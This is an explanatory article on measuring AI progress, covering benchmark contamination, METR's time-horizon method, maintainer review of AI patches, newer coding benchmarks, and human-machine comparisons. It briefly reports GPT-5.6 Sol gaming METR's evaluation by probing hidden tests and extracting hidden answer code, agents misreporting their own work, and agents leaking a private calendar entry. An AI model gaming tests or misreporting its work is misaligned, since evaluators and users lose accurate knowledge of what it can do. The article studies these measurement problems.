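Beger and colleagues ran a small test that supports this suspicion. They replaced the digits in the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with symbols, so that 0 became "!" and 1 became "?". The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower on both sets in each of two runs. Training may have tuned the model to the digit format, or it may have been using the digits' numerical values as a shortcut. Alternatively, models may process rows of punctuation less accurately for reasons unrelated to ARC.

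### What the remedies leave open

**Fresh tasks** guard against recall, because a model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when its training ended. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continually collect new issues from GitHub. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an initial benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 repositories, compared with 12 repositories in SWE-bench. Its maintainers run a private leaderboard to keep the testing consistent. They also warn that teams often develop their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench, so a harness can be tuned to the benchmark even if the model has never seen the answers.

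Tasks don't stay new for long, so each generation of models needs a new set, and scores on it aren't strictly comparable with those on the last. Automatic collection may also let in more tasks with faulty tests. Mondorf and colleagues' generator can easily produce new puzzles, but they reviewed all 1,600 of their puzzles by hand and had to correct 6.2%. A company could also train a model on puzzles from the same generator, which would make new ones familiar too.

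Private test sets keep the answers off the web, but developers can still train a model on similar public tasks. They also make it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks.

Blocking network access stops an agent from looking up a fix online. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent's environment can connect only to the model itself, and the code no longer comes with its later history. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't stop a model from recalling a fix it has memorised, since the fixes are public and older than the models they tested. The network block also prevents an agent from reading documentation online, as an engineer normally would.

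It is hard to show that a benchmark is free of all these problems. Yang, Qin and colleagues checked nine set-ups on a public leaderboard for agents for exposure in training, answers looked up during the test, and answers leaked by the harness. They could not fully rule out any of the three in any set-up, and they confirmed leaks through the harness in four, which did not include SWE-bench.

### How much of the rise these routes explain

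The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 80.9% in February 2026, a gain of 47.7 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the largest drop on the full set of tasks was 11.2 points. If familiarity added about as much to the best systems' scores, it would explain roughly a quarter of the gain, and less if it also raised the earlier models' scores. This estimate is rough because they did not test the strongest models, which may have memorized more.

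On SWE-Bench Pro, access to published fixes raised one model's score by about 16 points and another's by perhaps 23. These effects are large, but much smaller than the 57-point rise in the best score on the public tasks over eight months. Lookup also can't explain Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on V2, because the network was blocked. Memory may have contributed to that score, and the best way to find out how much would be to test the same systems on equally difficult new tasks.

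The effect is harder to quantify for ARC. Familiarity with the format was not enough for a high score in 2025. Gemini 3 Deep Think had already learned the colour scheme, but the best system on ARC-AGI-2 at the time, also built on a Gemini 3 model, scored only 54%. The best score later rose to 95.8%, so something else must have helped, possibly including much more practice on similar puzzles. The ConceptARC results can't be used to estimate how many of those later answers came from shortcuts, because they come from simpler puzzles and older models. None of these studies tested ARC-AGI-3.

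## Measuring how long a task a model can finish

Reviewers expected most tasks in SWE-bench Verified to take an engineer less than an hour, so a high score is little evidence of how a model would do on a two-day job. METR's time horizon is the most direct attempt to measure how models perform on longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

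The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### From human times to a curve

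*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

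METR first timed people doing the tasks. For most tasks, it paid contractors with about five years of relevant experience, gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and offered bonuses for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Researchers estimated the length of tasks without good timings.

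Failed human attempts don't count toward a task's length. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since some of the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Underestimating task lengths would make models look less capable than they are.

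Next, each model attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure). A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded result, such as how fast the code runs, an attempt succeeds if it at least matches human performance.

Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

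Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

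### A curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two points are enough to recover the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so, with natural logarithms and times in minutes:

β = log 4 / log(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this β, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

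| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve can also give a rough prediction for SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues assigned the reviewers' four time categories single values of 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes. Weighting the predictions for those lengths by the number of tasks in each category gives an expected score of about 83%, close to the best reported score in February 2026, which was 80.9%. The match is partly luck, because METR's tasks are different and the reviewers probably underestimated many of the times. Still, a model could score about 80% on SWE-bench Verified and fail two out of three tasks that take a person two working days.

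The exact percentages depend on a very uncertain horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours.

### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's result together.

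In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks and new testing software. It re-estimated 14 models, including these five:

| Model | Original tasks, minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
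| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Much of this apparent speedup comes from the new tasks. The models had not changed, but the early GPT-4 models did worse on these tasks than before and GPT-5 did better. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

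In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to about 20%. By then it had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, said in March that her January forecast of the longest horizon reaching 24 hours by the end of the year was much too conservative. However, she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

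Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell from this result whether progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically, so AI progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

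### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using published results for six models and the reviewers' time estimates. The horizon on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.83 to 51 minutes, and sixfold on METR's tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes.

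The researchers doubt the time estimates. The analysis had treated tasks in the under-15-minute group as taking 3.9 minutes, but the four that METR timed had a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours, which is consistent with their estimates. If reviewers underestimated only the easy tasks, the weaker models' horizons came out too short, because those models solved mostly easy tasks, and the line from weak to strong models looks too steep.

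Six timed tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, and harnesses tuned to SWE-bench may also have contributed. Even so, a doubling time of 70 days is a poor measure of how fast models were improving at longer tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails, and by early 2026 it had too few. Of the 228 tasks in its set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five of those take 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "now nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

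Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

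| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the question is whether the model did the work as asked, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

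In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

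Tasks like these usually need human graders, who can disagree. Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to a few of METR's own software issues. Scores from developers who maintained the code agreed closely (correlations of 88% to 91%), but contractors' scores agreed much less (50% to 60%).

### Whether 50% is too low a bar

A 50% horizon can overstate what a model can do unsupervised, because failing half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs. A second attempt won't necessarily fix a failure, either. METR found that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon length, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

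METR replies that the choice of threshold hardly affects the trend. In the original study, 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For example, extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which isn't a reliable estimate.

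This answers the objection about the rate of progress, but the difference in level still matters to anyone who relies on the model. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.5 the gap was nearly elevenfold. If both horizons grow at the same rate, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would need about 3.4 doublings to reach today's 50% horizon, which would take about ten months with a doubling time of 89 days or almost two years with one of 207 days.

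People don't do very well by this measure either. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same curve to their contractors' attempts and found a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to another task.

### Cleaner tasks than real work

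METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals may change. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people nonetheless sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

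Kwa and colleagues measured the messiness of the longer tasks by counting how many of 16 features of real work each had, such as limited resources, a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points among tasks of the same length. But models made similar progress on the messier and cleaner halves of the set. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025.

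This supports METR's view that messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement, but only for moderately messy tasks. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness features, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

Familiarity with the project also affects how long a task takes. In the experiment with METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Three models from 2024 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the code.

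Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own research tasks. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

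Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points per month, but it supports Naam's view of the horizon's level, since METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. Part of that gap may come from how the tasks were timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the company's code, a freelancer would need much longer for the same tasks.

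The calculation is less clear about growth. At 50% success, the horizon doubles about every five months, which is no slower than METR's long-term trend. Naam finds much slower growth in the 80% horizon from June to October. The rough curve also shows slow growth at 80%, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although both values are far below the lengths of the tasks OpenAI reported. If this pattern is real, METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate does not hold for OpenAI's internal work.

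## Whether passing the tests means the work is done

SWE-bench and most of METR's time-horizon tasks use automatic grading, which checks how code behaves. On a real project, a change also has to satisfy the maintainers. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests.

### Maintainers as graders

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results use the 265 patches that passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected any model's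 patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally do, and decided whether to merge it or ask for changes. They didn't know which patches came from AI. As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these and would have sent back the other 15 or so.

Reviewers differ over what is good enough. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had its patches accepted on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

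The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain because the control group was small. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, with 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure may partly reflect a strict reviewer.

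### Why they sent patches back

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for instance by being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Tests of behaviour can't catch bad style, but better tests might have caught the functional faults, which fits the evidence from Yu and colleagues that SWE-bench's tests let some wrong repairs through.

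The reasons patches failed changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in patches that had passed. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many of the failures were now for code quality alone rather than for failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

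To check whether maintainers were rejecting nearly finished work over small details, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models still scored only about half as high by this standard as they did on the tests.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores, though that result could also be chance.

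METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after review and better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Removing leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests favoured the AI patches. Other conditions may have exaggerated the gap. For example, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the control group's acceptance rate.

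Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so the study can't show how maintainers would judge the best systems of late 2026. Several newer benchmarks have tested later models on larger jobs, though mostly with automated graders.

### Most of a request, or all of it

In October 2026, researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities released Co-Design Bench, which tests changes to existing applications. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), a news report on the benchmark, says that the researchers started from 37,463 requests in real coding sessions. They looked for cases where users had struggled with an AI tool, such as when users reworded a request several times or undid the tool's changes by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria for them.

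| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% |

A task has about 8.5 criteria on average. If Astra had a 69.9% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would complete only about 5% of the tasks:

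0.699^8.5 ≈ 0.05

Astra completed five times as many tasks as expected if its failures were independent, so it must meet every criterion on some tasks and miss several on others. Uneven task sizes may explain part of the difference. For example, if half the tasks had four criteria and half had 13, Astra would still complete about 12% of them with independent failures.

The clustering also shows that when Astra didn't complete a task, it usually missed several criteria rather than just one. For the overall average to be 69.9%, it must have met about 59% of the criteria on those tasks. With 8.5 criteria per task, that means it missed three or four.

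Astra completed 41% of the tasks that called for local edits, but only 17.9% of those that needed coordinated changes across a whole codebase. The local-edit tasks could include instructions in images, recordings or documents. All ten models tested did worse on tasks that combined three or four types of change than on tasks that involved one or two.

The researchers' software graded each application by operating it in a browser and inspecting its code. A separate check looked for features that only appeared to work. menow.fr's *Créer une application avec l'IA* gives examples of faults that can leave such a job incomplete, including a button that does nothing and a table whose total doesn't update when a value changes. It also cautions that the benchmark favours difficult requests by design and doesn't let users correct the agent as it works. The 26.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often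 Astra succeeds at ordinary requests.

Near misses are more common on some other tests. *BlenderWorld* (2026) tests whether models can recreate real-world references as 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 94 of 223 tasks and missed exactly one on another 64. Allowing one miss would raise its score from 42% to 71%.

Some missed criteria matter more than others, so *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineers' work, grades its criteria by severity. It has 1,287 criteria across 60 tasks but classes only 374 as decisive, and an attempt passes if it meets all the decisive criteria for its task. If a system met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it would meet all 21 criteria of an average task about a third of the time, but the six decisive ones about 73% of the time. Many of the decisive criteria concern truthful reporting, so an agent can write good code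 and still fail because it misreported what it had done.

### Moving a whole codebase

A migration moves a working program to a different language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the program does. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 migrations of real open-source projects, such as rewriting a C library in Rust. Agents had 6 to 30 hours for each task.

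Ordinary tests are not enough here, because the original program would pass all of them before the agent had done anything. Hong and colleagues therefore used three stages of grading:

1. A language model compares the old and new code to check that the migration really happened.
2. Fixed tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. Each task has about 6,500 checks on average, and a single failure means a score of zero.
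3. Six coding agents each have an hour to find a difference that the fixed tests missed. To reject the migration, an agent has to supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

Eight models, at various effort settings, made 520 attempts. Of these, 340 passed the audit, 88 also passed every fixed check, and only 28 (5.4%) survived all six agents. On 13 of the 20 tasks, no attempt succeeded. The total includes weak models and low effort settings, but the best combination, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort, completed only 5 of the 20 tasks. The models are from mid-2026 or earlier and do not include GPT-6 Astra.

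Thirty attempts passed every fixed check but failed the audit. Five of these were Rust versions of cmark, a text-formatting library, that copied the original C code's structure statement by statement. They failed because the move to Rust was meant to gain its protection against memory errors, which requires a redesign. A project that only wanted to stop using C might have accepted them.

Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed behaviour checks, but only 26% passed them all. Across all 520 attempts, 18 missed exactly one check. Four models failed the same single check out of 21,769 for one web application because they had changed the form of the site's addresses, which would break every bookmark and shared link. Hong and colleagues argue that faults like this would cause real trouble, so it is reasonable to count them as failures. But a system could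 finish almost all of a migration, leave a bug that an engineer could fix quickly, and get no credit.

The six agents rejected 60 of the 88 attempts that reached them. An agent that found a fault typically took about 17 minutes to do so. Some faults were obscure. For example, a library rewritten in the language Zig treated a date as ordinary text if its seconds contained a decimal comma, while the original recognised it as a date. A careful human engineer might have missed this too, so passing all six agents' checks may be a higher standard than many professional migrations would meet.

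### The same task three times

One successful attempt doesn't show that a system is reliable. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or comparing payment records. The tasks are based on more than 10 million real user requests and set among realistic files, some of them out of date. Each model attempted each task three times with the same harness and effort setting.

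GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 62.5% of single attempts. Given three attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If every attempt had the same independent 62.5% chance, the last two figures would be about 95% and 24%. Astra therefore tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near that model's time horizon.

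It also limits how much a user gains by asking again. After a failed first attempt, two more tries would produce at least one success only about a third of the time, compared with 86% if the attempts were independent.

As on Co-Design Bench, a task counts as done only if the answer meets every criterion. In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant that all the guests at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. One restaurant is open according to a saved listing, but closed for a private event according to an email. Across all models and settings, the agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name all the files that supported the choice. The task asks for the decisive files, so these answers were incomplete, but they got the same grade as a recommendation for the closed restaurant.

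A correct answer can also include something harmful. In another task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to help choose a clinic appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion like this one.

Errors in grading may make the models look less reliable than they are. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks and agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged answers graded repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. A system could give a good answer three times and still be marked as failing at least once. Grading errors can also pass bad answers, so the size and direction of the net effect are unclear.

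### Strong results on private code

Snowflake, a data-storage and analysis company, found that agents performed much better on its own software. Its benchmark, SnowPR, has 65 tasks taken from changes that its engineers had written, reviewed and merged. Nearly all come from one private codebase with 17 million lines of code, not counting tests. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts.

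The engineers' own changes averaged 262 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. The code is private, so the models can't have memorised the fixes from public sources. This is good evidence that high scores on coding benchmarks don't depend entirely on familiarity with famous open-source projects.

Snowflake ran the test itself, and its own agent, Cortex Code, solved the most tasks, running Claude Opus 5 in a mode not yet available to customers. Snowflake also used SnowPR to develop Cortex Code, so the agent may be better suited to these tasks than to other work. However, Claude Code and Cursor, two coding agents from other companies, succeeded about as often per attempt as Cortex Code did with the same model. Snowflake's interest in the result therefore casts more doubt on the ranking of agents than on the finding that good agents can do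 these tasks.

Counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds is generous, because someone has to know which attempt worked. SnowPR uses hidden tests to identify it, but an engineer asking for a new feature often has no such tests yet and would have to review all three versions or write the tests first.

Agents passed 80% of attempts on changes to Java code alone, but 55% on changes that involved both Java and C++. The 55% figure may come from as few as two tasks, so it is only weak evidence that work across several parts of a system is harder.

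### Why the same model scores 99% and 18%

Claude Opus 5 took four of these coding tests, so differences between models can't explain the spread in its results.

| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | One attempt passes all the hidden tests | 99.4% |
| SnowPR | At least one of three attempts passes all the hidden tests | 62 of 65 (95.4%), in Cortex Code |
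| SWE Refactor Bench | The migration passes the audit, every fixed check and six agents | 5 of 20 (25%), at its best effort setting |
| Co-Design Bench | The application meets every hidden criterion | 18.3% |

The number of requirements is part of the explanation. A system that passes each of 6,500 checks with 99.99% probability, independently of the others, would pass them all only about 52% of the time. Real checks overlap, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but a whole migration still offers many more chances to make a mistake than a single bug fix.

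The number of checks per task can't explain the results alone, since a SWE-bench task can have dozens of tests and a Co-Design task has only about eight or nine criteria. The instructions probably matter too. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro made sure the revised instructions stated the behaviour the tests checked, and Snowflake rejected changes whose tests needed more than a description could specify. Co-Design Bench, by contrast, selected requests that had already caused trouble for users and AI tools, so some of its low scores may come from requests that are hard to interpret rather than from an inability to write the code.

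Pass rates can change a lot with the method of checking, even when the work stays the same. If SWE Refactor Bench had used only its fixed tests, 118 attempts would have passed instead of 28. On the restaurant task in ShellBench, 29% of attempts passed under the full rules, but 91% would have passed without the requirement to name the supporting files. Stricter checking can catch serious faults, as in the migrations, or penalise an answer that many users would have found good enough.

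Requiring repeated success also lowers the score. GPT-6 Astra scores 26 points higher on ShellBench when one success in three attempts is enough than when all three must succeed. The lower score matters more to someone who wants to leave a recurring job unattended, and the higher one to someone who can easily recognise a good answer and discard the others.

The coding tests also leave out much of what engineers ask agents to do. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) compares SWE-Bench Pro with sessions recorded in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but well under half of the messages in sessions where the engineer wrote at least three messages. In the other messages, engineers asked agents to explain code, plan changes, review work or reorganise existing code. These figures don't show what share of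 the work the benchmark misses, because a question may take an agent seconds while a new feature takes an hour.

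## How far a benchmark gap counts against general capability

In its March 2026 announcement of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize put two scores next to each other: 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Many readers would conclude from such a gap that the models lacked general intelligence. Written out, the argument is:

1. A system with general capability can do whatever ordinary people can do.
2. Ordinary people can do the tasks in this benchmark.
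3. The model can't do them.
4. Therefore, the model lacks general capability.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The third is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that a model is unable to do the tasks, and a benchmark shows only that the model did not do them.

### What "general" has to include

ARC Prize defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If AGI means this, Premise 1 is true by definition. A system is not AGI if there is even one skill that people can learn and it can't.

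Other definitions are looser. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) cites a well-known 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. A system could cover a broad range and still fail in some environments. The paper also describes, and rejects, economic definitions, which require a system to do a large share of the work people are paid for. A model that lost every ARC game could meet that standard, since hardly anyone is paid to play them. The same benchmark gap can therefore refute a claim of AGI under one definition and be irrelevant under another.

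### Which people can do the tasks

Premise 2 is false for SWE-bench, because most people can't program. Claude 2's score of 1.96% in 2023 was very low by the standards of professional developers, but most adults would have scored zero. A low SWE-bench score can therefore show that a model is a poor software engineer, but not that it lacks an ability that ordinary people have.

ARC fits the argument better, since its tasks need no training. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of more than 66 approaches to the puzzles, overstates human performance when it claims that humans reach nearly 100% on every version with minimal effort. In ARC Prize's own tests, people succeeded in 66% of their attempts at ARC-AGI-2 test grids and finished 42% of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games. For nearly every task, some people succeed, but not the same people each time. If failing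 a task that a few others can solve showed a lack of general capability, most of the human testers would lack it too.

Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of bias "anthropofabulation": scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. He observes that researchers have been very sceptical of machines' scores but have hardly examined the human ones. On ARC-AGI-3, the models of March 2026 would have been far behind the average tester too, so a weaker form of premise 2 still holds: ordinary people can do many of these tasks, and those models could do almost none.

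### From "did not" to "cannot"

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, a native English speaker who once says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to AI.

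Firestone gives two examples of how researchers tell the difference. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an object floated without support, they stared longer, apparently surprised. The babies knew something about gravity, but poor control of their hands had hidden it. The second example is about chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak even when raised among English speakers, perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure was much better evidence of a missing ability than chimpanzees' failure to speak.

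For machines, Firestone recommends three ways of making a comparison fair, each taken from research on image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it made the cat look more like a dog to people as well.
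- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the network's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People's recognition of a cropped picture collapses suddenly below a certain size, and networks' recognition seemed to fade gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops chosen to suit networks, the networks' recognition collapsed suddenly too.

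In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without its earlier private reasoning and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, which shows how much of a model's ability such a constraint can hide. Firestone's second recommendation suggests another experiment, in which a chain of people would play an ARC-AGI-3 game, each making one move and seeing only the earlier grids and any notes left by previous players. Their score would give a fairer human comparison for the Standard harness, which puts a model in much the same position.

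A gap between people and machines can remain even when the test is fair. In one study that Firestone discusses, nine image-recognition networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep, because the pictures were simple, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and human limits couldn't explain a task on which people did better.

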